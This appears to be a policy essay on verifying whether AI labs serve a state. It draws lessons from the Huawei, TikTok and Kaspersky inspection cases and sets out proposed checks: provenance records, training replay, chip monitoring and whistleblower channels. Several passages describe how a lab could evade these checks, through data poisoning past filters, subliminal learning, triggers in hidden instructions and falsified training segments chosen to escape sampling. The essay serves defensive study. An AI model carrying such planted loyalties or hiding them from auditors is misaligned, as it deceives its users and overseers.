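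Huawei owned the centre and paid the staff. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this in 2013, and the government responded with an oversight board, which was chaired by a senior official from the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and included Huawei representatives. An accounting firm checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering with the centre's work. Huawei paid the inspectors and a security service directed them, which perhaps kept either from having too much influence.

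The board's first three annual reports, from 2015 to 2017, concluded that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance" of this. One problem was that Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't reliably give the same result twice, so the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

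The 2019 report was harsher about Huawei's engineering. In one product, inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Engineers who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily have missed it in the others. But GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference.

That judgement is plausible, because defects spread across so much of the code look more like carelessness than sabotage. A well-hidden flaw found only in the equipment for British networks would have been more worrying, as would a flaw that Chinese hackers used before anyone had reported it. Still, a spy could hide a deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones, and a hostile service with no influence over the company can exploit the accidental flaws.

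American trade restrictions, rather than the inspections, led Britain to ban Huawei from its 5G networks. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer confidently assess equipment built with substitutes. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

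According to documents from Edward Snowden that newspapers published in 2014, the NSA broke into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links to the Chinese military and partly to learn how to exploit the company's products. The documents did not show whether Huawei was independent or a front.

### TikTok and Kaspersky

TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the US government more control than Huawei had offered Britain. Under a plan called Project Texas, the American company Oracle would store US users' data, inspect TikTok's source code and build the app from the code it had inspected. The government could have shut TikTok down for certain violations. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

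American officials rejected the plan as insufficient. In court they argued that the code ran to about 2 billion lines and kept changing, and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. They also didn't trust ByteDance to keep its promises. ByteDance had admitted in 2022 that employees improperly obtained data on American journalists. This showed that staff could misuse the data, but it wasn't evidence of a state order, because the employees were trying to find the source of company leaks.

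In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban because of the risk to users' data, although the government had presented no public evidence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on the app. A year later a new joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent. Its main investors include Oracle and MGX, an Emirati investment company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs G42. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. The sale did not establish what China had done with the app before.

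In October 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, to find secret NSA hacking tools on a contractor's home computer. Israeli spies had reportedly watched this from inside Kaspersky's network. Kaspersky said that its software had correctly flagged the tools as malware in 2014 and uploaded them for analysis, and that its chief executive had ordered the files deleted.

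The company responded by opening transparency centres, the first in Zurich in 2018. Governments and business customers could read its source code, updates and detection rules there, and check that the code matched the finished product. The company also moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland.

None of this removed the governments' main worry. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and it receives new instructions many times a day. A clean review therefore gives little assurance about later updates, especially one sent to a single customer. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus software. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned its sale to Americans and, from that September, its updates. The department reasoned that Russia could compel the company to cooperate and that none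 of Kaspersky's proposed safeguards would prevent this.

### Access, independence and what settled each case

| Case | What inspectors could see | How independent they were | What settled the suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | One foreign machine, interviews | The police were independent, but Swiss intelligence misled them | A leaked CIA history, backed by Swiss files |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The whole method, but not the origin of Q | Outside researchers | Leaked NSA documents |
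| Elliptic-curve seeds | The seeds and the public method | Outsiders, and anyone can repeat the work | A calculation |
| Huawei | Source code and equipment | Paid by Huawei, overseen by GCHQ | Nothing so far |
| TikTok | Source code and data controls | Oracle, which TikTok paid and which later became a part owner | Nothing so far |
| Kaspersky | Source code, updates and detection rules | Visitors could be independent, but Kaspersky hosted them | Nothing so far |

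Inspectors with more access did not reach more certain conclusions. Those who had source code never settled whether a state had interfered, while researchers who had only a published standard gave the best early warning in any of these cases. This is partly because the two groups faced different questions. A mathematician can show that a constant allows a backdoor, but reading Huawei's code can't show what Huawei would do if the Chinese government gave it an order next year. The American and British governments ended up acting on that future risk, so a clean inspection would probably not have changed the outcome for any of the three companies.

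Inspections can still be useful. The Banbury centre found flaws, and phone companies could fix some of them. Switzerland protected its own messages by testing its machines. Both checked whether a product was safe to use, which is easier to determine than who controls its maker.

### What carries over to trained models

An AI auditor would learn much less from source code than the staff in Banbury did. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and a model loyal to a state can run on the same code as one that isn't. The difference is in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read line by line. Visitors to a transparency centre who could read only a lab's code would therefore miss almost everything they needed to inspect.

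One of Huawei's problems, confirming that customers receive what the auditor inspected, is easier to solve for models with open weights. An auditor can compute a short digital fingerprint of the files and check that it matches the customer's copy. Confirming that the weights came from the training data the lab describes is much harder, because repeating the training of a large model could cost many millions of dollars and might still not produce identical weights. For a model behind an API, the lab could change the weights or hidden instructions after the audit, much as Kaspersky could send a new update. Proposals for secure inspection sites try to address some of these problems.

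The argument that cleared the elliptic curves doesn't transfer well to AI labs, because it relied on the NSA turning out to have had very few choices. In 2005 a European group called Brainpool went further and derived its curves from the digits of pi and e, which left it almost nothing to manipulate. A lab has far more freedom. Just deciding whether to include each of 70 optional documents in the training data gives 2^70 possible data sets, the amount of freedom that worried Bernstein and Lange. Labs could still explain unusual choices in a provenance record, and an unexplained one would deserve attention, as Q did.

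Crypto AG sold different machines to different customers, and a security service could do the same with an AI model, leaving the public version unaltered and weakening only the copy it supplies to a foreign ministry. An auditor would need to test the ministry's copy, in the language and on the tasks the ministry uses it for.

Huawei's messy code is also comparable to the flawed programs that DeepSeek's R1 wrote for imagined Tibetan and Uyghur customers. In both cases poor quality is a likely explanation, and inspectors can't tell from the flaws alone whether anyone intended them. Records of how the flaws got there would help more than finding more flaws.

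### The cases nobody has found

These six cases became famous, so they exclude operations that are still secret and suspicions that were forgotten before they were resolved. Of the three that have been largely settled, two involved real tampering and one apparently didn't, but that is almost no evidence of how many suspicions are true. If the CIA history had never leaked, the Crypto AG case might still look like an inconclusive police inquiry from the 1990s.

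The longer a secret arrangement has existed, the more likely it is to have come to light. If the chance of exposure were 2 percent a year (an invented number), about 64 percent of such arrangements would be public after 50 years, but only about 6 percent after three. Most of today's leading AI models are less than three years old.

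## Ways to verify a lab that cannot be taken at its word

Inspectors who read Huawei's source code still couldn't determine whether the company served the Chinese state. Researchers have proposed checks for AI labs that depend less on the lab's honesty. Some exist as working software, and others are only designs. The secrecy that protects a lab from spies hinders nearly all of these checks because it also keeps inspectors out.

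### Secrecy against spies and secrecy against inspectors

Arnold (2025) argues for secrecy in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He says that Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting American labs, that the labs are poorly protected, and that disclosure rules can't prevent theft. For the riskiest models, he wants the government to classify the models and the methods for building them, vet the staff, and audit the data centres. These measures protect against foreign spies, but if an American agency were directing the lab, the auditors would answer to the same government, and the rules could make it a crime for an engineer to tell anyone outside about it.

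The conflict also appears inside a single lab. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work of filtering training data among separate teams, so that few insiders understand the whole process. They accept that this concentrates power in those few. Fewer employees would also be able to notice if something was wrong.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes power meters as one way to check what a data centre is doing. But Arnold cites an attack that reconstructs a small model's design from its hardware's power consumption. A meter precise enough to expose a secret training run might therefore also help someone steal a model's design.

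The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* suggests a compromise in which states publish their methods for keeping AI under control but keep secret the methods that make it more capable. For methods that do both, it suggests publishing them without the sensitive details. But publishing a method doesn't show that a lab used it, so an inspector would still need records of how the lab trained a particular model.

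### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is a tamper-evident record of the data, computing work and intermediate versions from which a lab made a model. It relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the file. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. **Fix the data.** Before training, the lab hashes its documents and gives the inspector a combined hash. This reveals nothing about the documents, but the lab can't swap them later without detection.
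2. **Log the work.** During training, the lab records its settings and regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete intermediate version of the model. It links the hashes so that changing one entry would break the chain.
3. **Seal the record.** The lab hands over the final hash.
4. **Replay a sample.** Only now does the inspector choose segments of the training at random. She loads the checkpoint before each one, repeats the training and compares the result with the lab's record.
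5. **Check the deployed model.** She compares the hash of the inspected weights with the hash of the weights that customers are using.

The order matters, since a lab that knew which segments the inspector would choose could falsify the others. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds another safeguard to the first step. The hash of the data is used to generate the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing a single document would therefore change the whole run, so a lab can't easily invent a second, innocent history that ends at the same model.

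Storage is a practical problem. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, settings, data and other details at every training step, but expect this to create major bottlenecks. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving them every thousandth step would cut that to 200 terabytes, but an inspector might then have to replay up to a thousand steps to check one.

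The last step is harder for a model behind an API, because the lab could change it after the inspection. Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking the served model repeatedly, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also warn that someone could put a backdoor's trigger in the hidden instructions that accompany a model, without changing the weights.

### What researchers have built

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a prototype verifier on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 100 steps and planted three falsifications: a false report of the model's error, a false report of how much its weights had changed, and a skipped update. The verifier then drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded change in the weights was zero but the replay showed a change. It caught the other two falsifications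 when the researchers directed it to those steps.

The verifier took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, a modest time saving at this scale. It also needed the same type of chip and software as the trainer. Computers round numbers as they add them, and different chips add in different orders, so two honest runs can end with slightly different weights. If an inspector tolerates small differences, a dishonest lab could hide some cheating within that margin.

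Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed that room by writing arithmetic routines that give identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They used these routines to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch, and published all the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay any step on a single machine, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run.

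This is probably the strongest demonstration so far, but the training cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary software. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the model in the demonstration. The replay covers only the initial training, and labs shape much of a model's behaviour afterwards. Donaghy and colleagues also wanted people to inspect their work, which a lab working for a security service would not.

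Choi and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation. Memorization of a text is strongest just after a model trains on it, so each checkpoint should show fresh memorization of the documents that the lab claims to have just used. In experiments, mostly on the small GPT-2 model, the test detected invented checkpoints and a training history spliced together from two runs. It took as little as 1.3 percent of the original computing work. But they don't claim to have proved that the test is secure, and the full protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

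### How many segments an inspector must replay

Suppose a lab divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies k of them. An inspector replays s segments at random, and a replay always exposes a false one. Her chance of catching the lab is:

1 − C(1,000 − k, s) / C(1,000, s)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table shows how many segments she needs for a 90 percent chance.

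| Share of the training falsified | False segments | Segments to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 22 |
| 5% | 50 | 44 |
| 1% | 10 | 205 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 900 |

Sampling takes little computation and is effective against a lab that lies about much of its training. If the lab lied about only one segment, the inspector would have to repeat most of the run to catch it. One segment could be enough for a backdoor, since it would easily hold the 250 malicious documents that sufficed in the Anthropic experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions of data.

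An inspector could be more likely to catch tampering if she concentrated on segments that look unusual. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the model's error and weights, and compared this with purely random sampling at the same 90 percent target. When the tampering affected the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the ranking cut the audit time by 49 or 67 percent, depending on how many steps were affected. In a test with skipped updates, the audit took 38 percent longer, because none of the skipped steps ranked as unusual. A security service would presumably choose a falsification that such a ranking would miss.

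Replaying everything would close this gap. But Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every lab would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Full replay might be feasible for a few models that governments use in intelligence or weapons.

### What an accurate record could still hide

A lab could list poisoned documents in its data and train on them exactly as recorded, and every replay of the training would match the original run. Xia and colleagues do not intend their system to catch this. Donaghy and colleagues say that an exact replay doesn't remove a model's biases, although it lets an auditor know which data could have caused them.

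Finding the poisoned text would then be a separate task, and Banerjee and Aarne show how hard it could be. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. An attacker would need to plant about 287 million tokens, or roughly 0.0003 percent of the data, to get the equivalent of those 250 documents past the filter. They also cite the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked and still couldn't filter out the poisoned examples.

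Much of a modern model's training data comes from other models, which creates another gap. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output, provided both come from the same base model. A lab could give one model a secret loyalty, use it to write harmless text, and truthfully record that text as training data for the next model. An inspector would also need provenance records for the model that wrote the text.

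The record would still be useful as evidence. If auditors discovered a loyalty in the model years later, they could search the training data for its cause and see who supplied the documents. Without a record, the lab could claim that the loyalty came from text on the internet.

A dishonest lab could also keep a perfect record of one training run and carry out a second one in secret. If it published the second model under the first one's name, the hashes wouldn't match. But if it gave the second model privately to a ministry, inspectors might not know the model existed.

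In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes monitoring chips to find secret training runs. Each AI chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask their owners for training records that explained the hashes. Shavit estimated that, with 10 million chips in the world, about 232,000 chip checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. This would take about 232 inspectors, each doing 1,000 checks a year.

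Nobody has built this system. Shavit found no reliable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and many existing chips lack the security features the system needs. A secret loyalty also doesn't require a large training run. Lamerton and Roger planted one through brief fine-tuning that would be far too small for the system to detect.

### Inspecting a model without taking its secrets

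Replaying a segment of training requires the lab's data and weights, which few labs would hand to a rival state. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of computers with no outside connection that both sides trust. The lab first gives the inspector only hashes of the files, then later brings the files themselves to the cluster. There, the inspector's program checks them against the hashes and replays the training, and only the verdict leaves the cluster.

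Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals might run such a cluster. The inspector supplies and operates the computers, so the lab can't rig them. The lab controls the surrounding room, where it can block radio signals, watch the operators and search them on the way out. The design is sensible, but they still list building these clusters among the unsolved tasks.

Confidential computing is closer to ordinary commercial practice. Some chips can already encrypt data while they process it and certify which program they ran. A lab could use such chips to prove that it had run an agreed test, without showing anyone the model. But the inspector must trust the chip, and a lab with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat its protections. The American and Chinese governments also have reasons to distrust chips from each other's countries.

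For that reason, Baker and colleagues also consider external devices that record the data passing between chips. Both sides would examine the design, oversee the manufacture and take random samples apart to look for spying equipment. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips, so it isn't available yet.

Cryptography might eventually make some of this unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a lab can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a lab could prove that each update used approved data, then combine the proofs into one short certificate. The method covers only the small set of parameters that the lab adjusts in fine-tuning. In 2023 Shavit considered cryptographic methods too inefficient for training the most advanced models, and extending them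 to a full training run still looks distant.

Less advanced methods may be more useful for now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors with security clearances could examine secret work directly, but the state that issues a clearance can usually withdraw it, so an inspector who accused an agency might lose access. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a civilian example of confidential inspection, although it depended on Anthropic's consent.

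### Classified tests of Chinese models

Remler proposes that the US Department of Energy set up a classified programme of adversarial tests on Chinese models, which would not need China's consent. Like CAISI, the testers could run public weights without the developer seeing their questions. They could also use secret information on subjects such as weapons or Chinese espionage, and the developer couldn't train its next model to pass tests it had never seen.

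However, hardly anyone could check the results. If the department announced that it had found a backdoor but kept the evidence classified, a bank in Jakarta would still have to decide whether to believe the American government. The department could release the trigger once customers had stopped using the model, so that anyone with the weights could confirm the backdoor. The testers would also have the usual difficulty finding a planted loyalty.

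Remler also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. As of June 2026, the department had published three assessments, each weeks or months after the model's release. Three days is enough time for standard tests of hacking skill and political slant, but probably not for a serious search for hidden loyalties.

### What nuclear inspection can teach

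Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem to AI inspectors. As Shavit notes, the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a useful model or a dangerous one. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has let countries use nuclear power while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects most of them to check that they aren't making weapons. The agency had about 280 active inspectors in 2021, not many more than Shavit's scheme would need. Russia also let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties, in return for the same access.

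AI is easier to verify in one respect, because few factories can make suitably advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen worldwide, so governments could track new chips from the time they are made.

The comparison fails in more important ways:

- **Copying.** Uranium is hard to make and gives off radiation. Once a lab has trained a model, someone can copy the weights without leaving a trace.
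- **What inspectors look for.** An instrument can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. No instrument measures whom a model serves.
- **Who is exempt.** The treaty lets five countries, including the United States, China and Russia, keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA doesn't inspect their weapons laboratories. The closest nuclear equivalent to a security service's AI lab is therefore a place that the inspectors don't enter.

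Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued an undeclared weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. An AI agreement that covered only the training runs a lab chose to report would likewise leave secret runs uninspected.

### People inside the lab

An employee may know about a second run that does not appear in any record. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as separate checks, and consider each simpler and closer to ready for use than new hardware.

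A proposed whistleblower programme would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told the inspectors. Someone who trained a model in March would then notice if the lab had declared no training that month. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting wouldn't mark anyone out as an informant. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also help. Inspectors would ask colleagues the same narrow questions in interviews and look for inconsistencies.

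The chance that someone reports a secret loyalty depends heavily on how many people know about it and how frightened they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees know and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If only five people know, it falls to about 10 percent. It also falls to about 10 percent if all 50 know but fear cuts each person's chance to 0.2 percent.

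China's secrecy laws limit who knows about sensitive work, and its travel curbs make it harder to meet a foreign inspector abroad and riskier to anger officials. Regular meetings inside China would need the government's permission, and attendees might reasonably assume that state security was listening. Americans on classified projects can at least go to an inspector general.

An insider's tip is much more useful if inspectors can check it against sealed records. In 1977 an insider correctly told the Swiss police that Crypto AG was selling rigged machines, but the police couldn't confirm it. In the hardest case in the sampling table, an engineer could tell an inspector to replay segment 412, and the inspector would only have to replay that segment instead of 900. The engineer could stay anonymous, because the replay would provide the proof.

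### What a state might accept

States have accepted inspection when they wanted something in return. G42 published its safety framework while it was seeking American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might replace some bans on whole countries with narrower limits. That would give chip-importing states a reason to agree to verification, and American chipmakers a reason to support it.

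| Method | How far it has got | Why a state might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed training records | Works on small models | The hashes reveal no data and could reassure customers |
| Replay in a jointly secured cluster | Replay works on small models, but the cluster is only a design | Access to chips or a foreign market |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | A protocol for fine-tuning | The data and weights stay private |
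| Monitoring of AI chips | A design with unsolved problems | Rivals would face the same checks |
| Protected whistleblowers and interviews | Long used in other fields | Few reasons, unless a treaty requires it |
| Classified tests of open weights | Proposed | The developer's state has no say |

Labs could start by publishing hashes of their large training runs now, before any treaty exists, as Shavit suggests companies do. A hash would commit a lab to its account of a run while revealing almost none of its secrets, and inspectors could check the account later if the lab ever let them.

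Existing diplomacy is much less ambitious. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help if a model escaped its developer's control and both governments wanted to contain it. It would be far less useful for detecting a secret loyalty in a model, because the government that ordered the loyalty would have to report itself.

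Britain wants to reach a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Two of the four principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* are that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks and that developers report incidents quickly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a deal by the leaders' summit in November 2027, but has said the world can't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

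The principles don't specify who would choose the experts, what they could see, or whether the rules would cover models that security services build for themselves. According to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form the compact will take, and it would need the agreement of both China and the United States, which resists international regulation. A compact that covered only commercial developers would be easier to agree on, and it could still help with a company like DeepSeek if China joined.

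### Would a state ever open its most sensitive lab?

One objection to these methods is that a state will refuse to open the labs that matter most. A security service has little reason to let a rival examine its best model, and may not admit that the model exists. It could show inspectors a well-kept commercial lab and do the sensitive work elsewhere.

One reply is that refusing inspection would itself be revealing. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That inference holds only if the state has already agreed to inspections. Any intelligence agency would turn away an uninvited foreign auditor, so its refusal would reveal almost nothing about what was inside.

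A second reply is that outsiders don't need access to every lab. A foreign customer is mainly at risk from the models it uses, and it can refuse to buy any model that lacks a verified training record. DeepSeek wants foreign users and could lose them this way. This reply seems right for commercial models, at least where buyers have alternatives. But refusing to buy would not protect the Palestinians under surveillance by Unit 8200, because they aren't the unit's customers.

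*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* concedes that state agencies won't open up voluntarily, but argues that they never have. Inspectors general and legislative committees exist because somebody forced agencies to accept them. The post also warns that national security exemptions could become entrenched before anyone can impose similar oversight on AI. That concern seems justified in the United States, where the main federal AI rules already exclude national security systems. The argument from precedent is weak for China, where no institution outside the party could impose such oversight.

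For an agency's own model, the inspector would almost certainly have to be domestic and have a security clearance. The inspection might not happen for years, perhaps only after a change of government. The Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG depended partly on files that survived in an old bunker by luck. A legislature could now require agencies to seal a training record for every model and deposit the record's hash with a court. A later inquiry could use the hash to tell whether anyone had altered the record, and the hash would reveal nothing about the model.
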